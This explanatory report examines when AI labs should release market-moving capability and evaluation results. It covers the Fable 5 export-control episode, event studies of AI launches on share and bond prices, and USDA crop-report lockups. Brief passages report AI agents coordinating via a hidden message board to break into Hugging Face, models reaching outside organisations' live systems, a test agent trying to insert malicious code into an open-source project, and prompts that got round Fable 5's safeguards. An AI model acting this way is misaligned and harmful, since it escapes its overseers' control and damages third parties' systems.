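# When and how to release AI capability and evaluation results that move markets, rivals and policy

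## What is a market-moving AI result, and who knows it first?

A market-moving AI result is a finding about an AI model that changes share prices, competitors' plans or government policy once people learn of it. Most such findings come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab rarely publishes a result on the day it learns it, and until it does, a growing number of people inside and outside the lab know something that they could profit from or that officials would want to hear. Governments faced this problem long ago with crop forecasts and interest rates, as did securities regulators with company earnings, but there are few settled rules for AI results so far.

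On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service carries Anthropic's models, found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, describes about two weeks of review with the government and Amazon. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and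 that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, although it also reports that US government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Either way, the government imposed the controls before the review had established how serious the finding was.

### The basic terms

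The Amazon report contained a capability result, which is a finding about what an AI model can do, such as a test score, a discovery the model made or a measure of progress during training. Labs get most capability results from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or risks. A lab may run an evaluation itself or leave it to an outside body. ARC Prize, for example, administers ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this test puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, singled out that model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as the most impressive number in OpenAI's September launch.

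A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and risks. Labs often revise these reports after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, then replaced the model's scores on a health test on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original runs. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) changed its summary of alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from "low" to "very low" on 25 June, more than two weeks after release and during the export-control shutdown. Some results are also hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest scores, partly because they depend on the company's internal testing frameworks.

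An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and say nothing about it until a set time. Whether the recipient may trade in the meantime is a separate matter. That depends on whether the result is material nonpublic information, meaning information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. Regulation FD, a US rule adopted in 2000, uses the same concept to restrict what listed companies may tell some investors before others.

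Information from one company can be material to the shares of another. OpenAI has no public shares, but reports in June 2026 that it might delay its stock market listing hurt the shares of several banks and of SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of its main investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). An OpenAI employee who knew of the possible delay beforehand would have held market-sensitive information about those companies.

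### Six kinds of result

AI results differ enough in who is hurt by early or late publication that one rule is unlikely to suit them all. Most results on record fall into six kinds.

1. Routine scores of an unreleased model. These include test results and measures of training progress, such as perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Lab staff see such numbers all the time. They can still turn political: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a basis for coordinating a slowdown of AI development, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported.
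2. A dangerous-capability finding. The lab concludes that a model could help somebody do serious harm. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability under the company's own safety rules, because a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them with no human steering it along the way. Findings can also land in between. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not stand in for the rare experts that a new weapon would require.
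3. A result that breaks something in use, such as a software flaw or a weakness in a cipher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers did not know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Such a flaw belongs to somebody else, who needs time to repair it before attackers hear of it.
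4. A safety incident, in which a model does damage or gets outside its limits. In late July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.
5. A decision to delay or cancel a model. Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, and OpenAI paused Astra's training earlier in 2026 after an incident that involved other models. A decision like this is a fact about a company's plans, so no outside tester can check it.
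6. A government's evaluation of someone else's model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and 17 of the 19 came from Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had switched on internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards on purpose, so the runs did not resemble ordinary use, notes Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. With results of this kind the lab does not fully control when the news comes out.

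One model can produce several kinds of market-moving result at once. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a dangerous-capability finding and a stock of flaws in other companies' software, and Anthropic decided to withhold the model.

### From the training run to the public page

Mythos Preview is also the case with the best-documented dates. The result to trace is its jump in ability to find and exploit software flaws.

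The training team was the first to see signs that the model would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried Anthropic's decision-makers enough that they ordered a 24-hour internal review before wide use inside the company, to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. They had never done this before. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, and from then on the whole workforce could discover what the model could do. The company's testing found the leap in cyber skills. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyber risk and other dangers, and a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software got access for defensive work only. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after the internal launch, and corrected it the next day. The general public could first use a model of this class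 when Fable 5 was released on 9 June, nine weeks after the system card.

Anthropic redacted passages in the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, some because they could aid misuse and others because they were commercially sensitive. Technical staff could read the full text, and Anthropic promised to share it with some external reviewers.

OpenAI's Astra is a second example of how long executives hold a finding before making it public. OpenAI determined "soon after" the Hugging Face breach of late July that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, and it told the public on 3 September, so it held the finding for about five weeks at most.

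It is harder to say when cloud and chip partners learn of a result. They probably see little of the scores, but they do see orders for computing power, and a cloud company that will carry a model must know roughly when it is coming in order to prepare. A reasonable guess, though only a guess, is that they know days to a few weeks before release. Some of these partners have mixed interests. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic while owning xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and The News International's *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (2026) attributes more than half of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue to its AI division and contracts with clients such as Anthropic. If Anthropic cancelled a large training run, a supplier on that scale might notice before any journalist did.

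The clearest figure for how early external evaluators get a lab's model comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous autonomy in AI. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. ARC Prize had Astra's score ready for launch day, so its staff also knew the result beforehand.

Government testers now have a rough benchmark for early access too. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most capable models. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of such access in their release plans. Because the scheme is voluntary and American, access elsewhere depends on the lab. The UK institute tested Fable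 5 before launch, according to Anthropic in Quartz (2026), but then did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Early customers and reporters find out last, shortly before the public. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, on how Astra did in Cognition's internal tests, so at least one customer had used it before launch day. OpenAI briefed the press on Wednesday 2 September, about a day before launch. On 3 September it began an ordinary staged release, opening the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow over the next few days.

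A major finding seems to stay out of public view for roughly four to six weeks after a lab recognises it. That estimate rests on three or four cases, some only roughly dated, and it doesn't cover findings that start outside the lab or events that nobody has noticed. Fable 5 is an example of the first, since officials were acting on a partner's report three days after launch. As an example of the second, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found three cases where its models had got into other organisations' live systems. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for months, so there were no insiders during that time.

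### Prices, rivals and policy

When a result comes out, investors revise what the lab, its suppliers and its competitors are worth. Rival labs learn that something is possible or dangerous and change their plans, and officials decide whether to step in. These effects also influence one another. SpaceX shares fell 4% on 13 October 2026, which Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Drops 4% on Agreement to Testify in New York City*, attributed to the company's agreement to testify in a city council inquiry into AI safety. A one-day fall that coincides with one news story is weak evidence of cause, but it is plausible that policy affects share prices in this way.

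The best time to publish a result depends on which of its effects you consider. During the six weeks of Mythos Preview, publishing to everyone as early as possible would have been fairest to investors, since each further week added people who knew. But it would have been close to the worst choice for the makers of operating systems and browsers, because attackers would have learned what was possible on the same day as the people who had to fix the flaws. Anthropic sided with the defenders and told a limited group first. The partners in that programme include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all with publicly traded shares, and Microsoft and Google make widely used operating systems and browsers. Some of the partners' employees therefore knew early that a model could break the sort of software their employers sell, which gave them an opportunity to trade, whether or not anyone used it.

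A lab that has found a dangerous ability may want competitors to hear late, so that they don't race to match it. But a lab whose agents have escaped their limits should want competitors to hear at once, because their systems may have the same fault. Anthropic, for example, began searching its own records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Investors might prefer to wait for a full account of such an incident, since it is easy to misprice one that is only half understood.

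In policy, speed can conflict with accuracy. Testers who see a model before release can still get the safeguards changed, and Ticong treats losing that chance as the main harm of the UK institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Yet the Fable 5 order shows the risk of a finding reaching officials before anyone has graded it. SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June, the same day as the order, as Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported. Anyone who knew that the government was about to restrict the newest models of an xAI competitor had information relevant to SpaceX shares in their first hours of trading.

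### Which labs have public shares

How much of this falls under securities law depends on who owns the lab. The leading American labs were owned as follows in early December 2026.

| Lab | Status | Where investors can buy in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq, symbol ANT |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed group | Alphabet, on Nasdaq |
| Meta's AI lab | Part of a listed group | Meta Platforms, on Nasdaq |
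| xAI | Part of a listed group since SpaceX's listing on 12 June 2026 | SpaceX, on Nasdaq, symbol SPCX |
| OpenAI | Private | No public shares |

For Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI, a model result is one item of news among many about a large company with other businesses, whereas Anthropic has no other business to dilute it. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and they closed the first day at $97.17, with investors buying in at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*).

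OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June and announced it because it expected the news to leak, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the safety concerns, said that OpenAI had discussed pausing as models reach new levels of ability, and argued that it must be free to make decisions that don't obviously benefit its business and shareholders.

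Anthropic went public and tried to keep that freedom through its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Nobody yet knows how well this structure will protect that freedom when a delay would cost shareholders a lot of money.

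Anthropic's most disruptive episodes of 2026 came before its stock was listed. It was a private company when it withheld Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic had only just filed confidentially for an IPO when the government shut off Fable 5 in June. *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential Filing* puts Anthropic's filing about a week before OpenAI announced its own. If either episode happened again now, every engineer, tester and partner who knew ahead of time would have inside information about a publicly traded stock.

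## Which AI announcements have moved markets, and by how much?

Few AI announcements have clearly moved share prices. The largest one-day effect on a big company so far is a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price, and most model launches have had no effect that can be distinguished from an ordinary day's trading. An announcement's effect is hard to isolate because share prices move every day for many reasons. To do this, economists use event studies, which compare what a price did around an announcement with what it would probably have done otherwise.

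### How an event study works

The method has five steps.

1. Pick the event date, the day on which investors learned the news. This isn't always the day on which somebody published it.
2. Pick the event window, the days around that date to count. Economists number trading days from the event, so [−1, +1] means the day before, the day itself and the day after.
3. Work out the expected return for each day in the window. The usual way is to take a stretch of earlier trading days, well clear of the event, and fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the return of a benchmark such as a market index. The slope of that line, beta, is how many percent the share usually moves when the benchmark moves 1%.
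4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return, and the sum over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare the sum with the share's ordinary day-to-day noise, or average over many events, to see whether chance could easily have produced it.

In symbols, with $R_t$ for the share's return on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ for the benchmark's return and $\alpha$ for any daily drift that the benchmark doesn't explain:

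$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t}), \qquad CAR = \sum_t AR_t$$

Suppose a chipmaker has a beta of 1.5 and no drift, and a lab launches a surprisingly cheap model on day 0.

| Day | Benchmark | Chipmaker | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −6.0% | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| +1 | +0.5% | +2.0% | +0.75% | +1.25% |
| Sum | | | | −3.75% |

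The choice of window can determine whether a launch appears to have moved a stock. If the chipmaker's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5 points (2 × √3), so a three-day return of −3.75% is unremarkable. But the −4.5% return on day 0 is more than twice the daily standard deviation, and most researchers would call it a real effect.

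Suppose a government also restricted chip exports on the morning of day 0, and that this alone would have lowered the chipmaker's share price by 3%. The day's abnormal return is still −4.5%, but the launch caused only 1.5 points of the drop, and the calculation can't separate the two effects. The method can also understate a launch's effect. If the launch scared investors so much that the whole benchmark fell, subtracting the benchmark's return removes part of the effect. Averaging over many launches reduces the first error as long as other news falls at random around them, but it doesn't reduce the second.

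### The record so far

Most discussion of AI news and markets concerns a few episodes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the releases of R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) measures market falls around Anthropic's announcements about AI agents in early 2026. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) covers the fall in tech stocks on 14 September. Launches that don't move markets rarely make the news, so the example of one in the table below comes from a calendar of 65 launches in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026).

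| News | When prices moved | What moved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025, a US market holiday: DeepSeek publishes R1 | 27 January 2025 | Nvidia −17.0%; US chip index −9.1%; Nasdaq 100 −3.0% | Taboga |
| 11 July 2025: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2 | No recorded reaction | One of 36 launches with no reliable average effect | Borri and colleagues |
| 27 January 2026: Anthropic webinar on using its coding agent in IT services | 26–28 January | IT-service firms −2.2% | Gong |
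| 23–24 February 2026: wide coverage of Anthropic's work on modernising old software | 23–25 February | IT-service firms −6.4%; banks, insurers and payment firms −2.6% | Gong |
| 5 March 2026: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 4–6 March | IT-service firms −0.04%; banks, insurers and payment firms −3.1% | Gong |
| 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | 16–17 July | Zhipu AI −35.1%; MiniMax −17.1%; US chip index −5.8%; Nvidia −4.6%; Nasdaq 100 −3.1% | Taboga |
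| 14 September 2026: AI executives call for a slowdown | 14 September | Nasdaq Composite −147 points, roughly half a percent | CBS News |

Gong's figures are cumulative abnormal returns, whereas Taboga's are raw price changes that include market-wide moves. None of these sources gives the hour of a release, which determines whether New York markets could react the same day. Even the day is uncertain for Kimi K3, which Taboga dates to Thursday 16 July and ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) dates to the Friday.

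Taboga's numbers allow a rough correction for market moves around the two Chinese launches. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17.0% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%. Nvidia's abnormal return was therefore −14% assuming a beta of 1, or −11% assuming a beta of 2, a very large drop either way. In the Kimi K3 window, Nvidia fell 4.6% and the index fell 3.1%. The abnormal return was −1.5% with a beta of 1 and +1.6% with a beta of 2, so Nvidia may simply have fallen with the rest of the market that week.

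### Why R1 took a week

DeepSeek published R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, when US markets were closed. They traded for the next four days but did not crash until Monday the 27th. According to Taboga, prices moved only after adoption data and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

The facts behind the crash were already public. R1's scores on mathematics and science tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for o1-preview. Both facts were known on launch day. The claim that frightened investors most was that the base model underneath R1 had cost about $5.6 million to train, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek had published that figure in its paper on the base model, V3, in late December 2024, about a month before Nvidia lost a sixth of its value.

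A training cost published in a technical paper can affect Nvidia's share price only after somebody works out that cheap training might mean fewer chip orders, and enough investors hear that argument and find it plausible. DeepSeek's sudden popularity probably gave them a reason to look. Nobody can prove this explanation, but it fits what happened in July 2026, when investors already knew the DeepSeek story and reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately.

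Investors' argument also seems to have been wrong, at least for the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga attributes this growth to cheaper AI, which led people to use much more of it.

The delay also complicates event studies. Borri and colleagues list R1 twice in their calendar, at its release and on 27 January, the date of "market recognition", but they calculate from the release. Because of the holiday, day 0 is 21 January and the crash falls on day +4. Their [0, +5] window therefore includes the crash, but their [−1, +1] and [0, +1] windows miss it.

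### Kimi K3 hit different companies

The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost the same amount around both Chinese launches, but in July 2026 other Chinese AI labs had the heaviest losses. Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which had the best-scoring open-weight model until K3 came out, lost more than a third of its market value in two days. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which run large AI labs inside much bigger businesses, barely moved, and Xiaomi's rose.

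Taboga thinks the two launches carried different news. R1 suggested that AI might need far less computing power than everyone had assumed, which was bad for the companies selling it. Moonshot priced K3 like a frontier model, and running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a useful saving but far smaller than R1's. So the news from K3 was that one more company could supply this quality at about this price, which hurts companies that sell the same thing and little else. This account is sensible, but Taboga arrived at it after seeing which shares fell, and two launches are too few to test it properly.

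Chipmakers' shares moved in both directions. CFi.CN's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026), a Chinese market report posted just after New York closed on the Friday, reports falls of 7% for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and 9% for SoftBank. ChinaTechNews reported that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai on the Monday because investors expected more competition among model developers to increase spending on local hardware.

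Some of the numbers that circulated about K3 look doubtful.

- The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying the Wall Street Journal in InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), put the chip index down about 10% for the week. Taboga's two-day figure is 5.8%. If both refer to the same index, something like 4% of the fall happened between Monday and Wednesday, before the launch.
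- CFi.CN has Nvidia down 1.2% and the Nasdaq 100 down 1%, against Taboga's 4.6% and 3.1%. The likeliest reason is that CFi.CN was describing a single day.
- ChinaTechNews quotes an estimate by Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, that the launch wiped $314 billion off the implied value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both still private. Taboga looked at futures on the two companies that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and these fell 5.0% and 1.8%. For a fall of at most 5% to amount to $314 billion, the two labs would have had to be worth more than $6 trillion together. Anthropic listed four months later at $1.5 trillion.

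Taboga acknowledges that the window overlapped with company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran. Any of these could have made the drop bigger or smaller, so in Taboga's view the raw figures can't serve even as an upper limit on K3's effect.

### The February 2026 sell-off and its date

Many banks and insurers still run systems written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Rewriting those systems is slow and expensive, and companies such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant earn money from maintaining or replacing them. In early 2026 Anthropic promoted its coding agents as a way to do this work much faster. IBM's shares then had their steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to a Reuters report that Gong cites.

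Gong sorted 31 listed companies into three groups: eight that sell services for old software, 16 financial companies that depend on it, and seven software or cloud companies for comparison. Expected returns came from trading between 120 and 20 days before each event, with the comparison group as benchmark. For the February event Gong set day 0 at 24 February and found these average cumulative abnormal returns:

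| Window around 24 February | Service firms | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| [0, +1] | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| [−1, +1] | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| [−3, +3] | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Gong takes this as a sign that the pattern is robust, since the service firms do worst in every window. But the top two rows differ only by the return on day −1, which is −5.5 points for the service firms. Nearly the whole effect came on 23 February, the day of a CNBC report that Gong left out of the results because it was so close to the 24th. So 24 February looks like the wrong event date, and is probably when newspapers reported a fall that had already happened. A reader who saw only the [0, +1] window would conclude that Anthropic's announcement had little effect.

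The 6.4% figure may also understate the fall in service firms' shares. Gong's comparison group includes Salesforce, Adobe, ServiceNow and Intuit, the sort of software companies whose shares were falling too that month because of fears about AI agents. The group's average abnormal return is zero by construction, so the estimate misses any general fall in software shares.

The results for financial firms are harder to explain. In theory they should gain if replacing old software gets cheaper, yet they lost 2.6% around the February news and 3.1% around the March report on jobs. Gong suggests that by March investors had started thinking about how disruptive reorganising would be. That may be right, but Gong proposed it after seeing the result.

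The other 2026 episode in the table is small. On 14 September the Nasdaq fell 147 points, about half a percent, after executives of AI companies called for slower development. A headline used the word "slump", but the Nasdaq often moves that much on days without notable news, and nobody has published an event study of that day.

### Studies of many launches at once

To avoid relying on famous cases, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski studied every major AI launch between March 2024 and March 2026. They measured how closely each US share tracked weekly growth in usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They sorted shares into five groups by this "AI beta" and calculated how much the top group beat the bottom group around each launch. Of the 65 launches, 29 came from the labs they class as frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI)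 and 36 from other providers.

| Top group minus bottom group | Frontier launches | Other launches |
|---|---|---|
| [0, +5], raw | 1.73% (t = 3.31) | 0.98% (t = 2.60) |
| [0, +5], adjusted for common risk factors | 0.93% (t = 1.80) | 0.25% (t = 0.72) |
| [−1, +1], adjusted | 0.61% (t = 1.62) | 0.28% (t = 1.19) |
| [0, +1], adjusted | 0.45% (t = 1.53) | 0.15% (t = 0.86) |

The t figure is the estimate divided by its uncertainty, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more. After the full adjustment, no window reaches that level, even for frontier launches. Frontier launches probably have a small effect, with no detectable effect for the others, which include Kimi K2, xAI's Grok 4 and several models from Alibaba and Mistral.

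A rise in AI-exposed shares around launches also doesn't mean that the shares most people have in mind, such as those of chip companies, rise. High-technology companies as a whole have an average AI beta close to zero. The chip designer AMD has one of the most negative betas, and the advertising-software company AppLovin has the most positive in the S&P 500.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds. A bond pays a fixed amount, so its price doesn't depend on how much money AI companies make. If the price moves when a model comes out, investors have changed their minds about something wider, such as economic growth or the chance of catastrophe. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI launched a model. Long-term yields (the annual return a buyer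 earns) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Their 30 windows, each 61 trading days long, are spread over about 800 trading days, so the average day falls inside more than two of them. To account for this overlap, they ran a regression that splits each day's change in yield among all the nearby launches, assuming that the effects add up. They then drew fake launch dates at random within each year, 5,000 times, and checked how often the fake dates produced a fall as large as the real one. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the p-value (the chance of so large a result if launches had no effect) was 0.039 for windows of 15 trading days either side of a launch and 0.132 for windows of 30. A different test, which keeps the launch dates and shifts the bond series back and forth in time, gave p-values of 0.080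 and 0.150. The evidence is therefore fairly convincing for the shorter window but not for the longer one.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the exercise with 47 launches, 23 of them open-weight. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed launches and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. With all launches pooled, the effect was close to zero. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500 and the shares of the big AI companies did worse around open launches than around closed ones, but these estimates were too noisy to rely on.

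The two bond papers disagree about what drives the effect. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around the 17 launches where forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, brought forward their expected date for general AI. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between such launches and the rest, and found that the licence mattered most. The samples differ, but Andrews and Farboodi report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, so the disagreement is unresolved.

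It isn't clear what the fall in yields means either. Standard theory predicts that yields rise when people expect faster growth, because they want to borrow against higher future income, and also when they fear extinction, because saving seems pointless. Falling yields would then mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of something extreme. thetwocents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post on work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, doubts that investors became more pessimistic. Their alternative explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, is that good AI news improves the US government's expected finances and so makes its debt safer.

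### How far to trust these numbers

Many of the famous cases are famous because prices fell. Of the 65 launches in the calendar from Borri and colleagues, R1 is the only one with a separate date for the market's reaction. Estimating the effect of a Chinese open-weight launch from R1 and Kimi K3 would give a Nasdaq fall of 3%. But the same calendar has about 20 other launches by Chinese labs, and hardly anyone remembers how the market moved after most of them.

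Overlapping news makes an announcement's effect hardest to measure on the days with the biggest moves. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, but model launches and the results of the US midterm elections arrived at about the same time. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, described a similar rout on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing. Nvidia fell 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and Anthropic 8.5%. Bomey's list of causes includes a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, a reported regulatory investigation into its accounting, tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, scrutiny of chip exports and votes to halt data centre building. An event study of a model launched that week would be nearly useless, because one day's data isn't enough to adjust for six other causes.

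Some estimates are large enough to be doubtful. Björkegren calculated that Andrews and Farboodi's earlier figures implied that launches in 2023 and 2024 alone had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was about 4.25%. It is hard to believe that a dozen or so chatbot launches had that much effect. Andrews and Farboodi's new version uses a better method for overlapping windows and passes more checks, and they still call the effects large.

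Prices also move before launches. In the bond data, yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days ahead. In the data from Borri and colleagues, the gap between the top and bottom groups reaches about 3.5% from five days before launch to ten days after. Only about 1.7 percentage points of that come between launch day and day five, and the gap then levels off, so roughly half the gain came before the public had the model.

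Early knowledge is one explanation for price moves before a release. METR had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and Björkegren notes that traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, began to bet more heavily on GPT-5 four days before its release. Leaks, such as the one that exposed Claude Mythos, can also inform traders early. But there are other explanations. Labs hint at their own launches on social media, launches cluster as labs respond to each other, and a share price that was already rising will appear to drift upwards before any chosen date. None of these studies has data on who was trading, so they cannot distinguish insiders from attentive outsiders.

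### What a lab could predict beforehand

All of this evidence comes from model launches, product announcements and one public appeal for a slowdown. Nobody has published an event study of dangerous-capability findings, safety incidents or government evaluations, the results whose timing people argue about most.

The content of a launch or product announcement is a fair guide to which shares will move. Chipmakers' shares fall after a credible claim that AI needs much less computing power. Shares in companies that sell little besides models fall when a strong rival model appears at a similar price. When an agent can do a particular kind of paid work, shares in the companies that sell that work fall, sometimes before the agent is widely used. Government bonds seem to move a little around launches, and how much probably depends on who can download the model. A new model that scores somewhat better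 than the last usually has no measurable effect on any single share.

Direction is harder to predict, as the financial firms in Gong's study and SMIC's rise both show, and size is harder still. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 came from the same company a year apart. The first had no recorded effect on prices, while a competitor lost a third of its value within two days of the second. A lab about to publish could reasonably name the five or ten companies most at risk, but it could not say whether they would lose 1% or 20%, because that depends on what investors already expect, what else happens that day and whether anyone argues that the result will affect a company's profits.

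Predicting reactions from the text of the news doesn't work much better. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on company news from 2024 and 2025 and had it predict returns for S&P 500 shares. The correlation between predicted and actual returns, known as the information coefficient, was 0.055 and 0.065 in two trial quarters. It fell to 0.020 on news from January to July 2026, which they had kept hidden until the end. No model they tested could distinguish market overreactions from underreactions, and none of the trading strategies they had registered in advance made a reliable profit after costs. The study covered all company news, so AI results might be easier to predict, but that seems unlikely because they are rare and technical.

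Anthropic's share price will be especially hard to forecast for a while, because estimating a beta normally takes about a hundred days of trading. When the company announced a delay on 30 November 2026, its shares had traded for six days, one of them in the middle of the November rout.

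## How do crop report lockups keep a number secret, and what are their limits?

A lab about to publish a result can often tell which companies' shares might move, but not by how much. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has faced the same uncertainty for more than a century. Its monthly crop reports estimate how much corn, cotton, wheat and soybeans American farmers will harvest. They move the prices of commodity futures, contracts to buy or sell a crop at a set price on a later date. To keep the estimates secret, staff prepare each report in a lockup, a sealed area that nobody may leave until the report comes out. The department adopted this practice after a scandal over cotton.

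### The cotton leak of 1905

In the early 1900s, rumours circulated that someone was passing USDA's crop figures to speculators. *The Story of U.S. Agricultural Estimates* (1969), USDA's own history, identifies the source as E. S. Holmes Jr., the associate statistician. John Hyde, the chief statistician, had given Holmes a great deal of responsibility. Holmes worked with a New York cotton speculator, Louis Van Riper, and the two reportedly made several hundred thousand dollars.

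At first, the three officials who settled the figures could leave the building once they had finished, according to AgriNews' *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report lockup* (2024), which retells a later USDA history. Holmes would meet Van Riper and tell him the number. Hyde did not believe anyone was leaking, but he ordered all three to stay in the work area until the report was out, to show that the system was honest.

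Holmes then began telling Van Riper in advance roughly what he expected the report to show, and used a window shade to confirm or correct the forecast. In the 1969 account, a shade halfway down the window meant the forecast was right. Halfway up the upper sash meant "sell", and halfway down the lower sash meant the figures were even better than Holmes had expected.

The scheme failed when officials changed the figures in the cotton report of 2 June 1905 after Holmes had sent his signal. One of his colleagues had asked for another look. Van Riper had already traded on the old figures and lost $20,000 to $30,000. He telegraphed a cotton growers' association in Atlanta to complain that the report was false, and in explaining why, he revealed that he had known the numbers beforehand.

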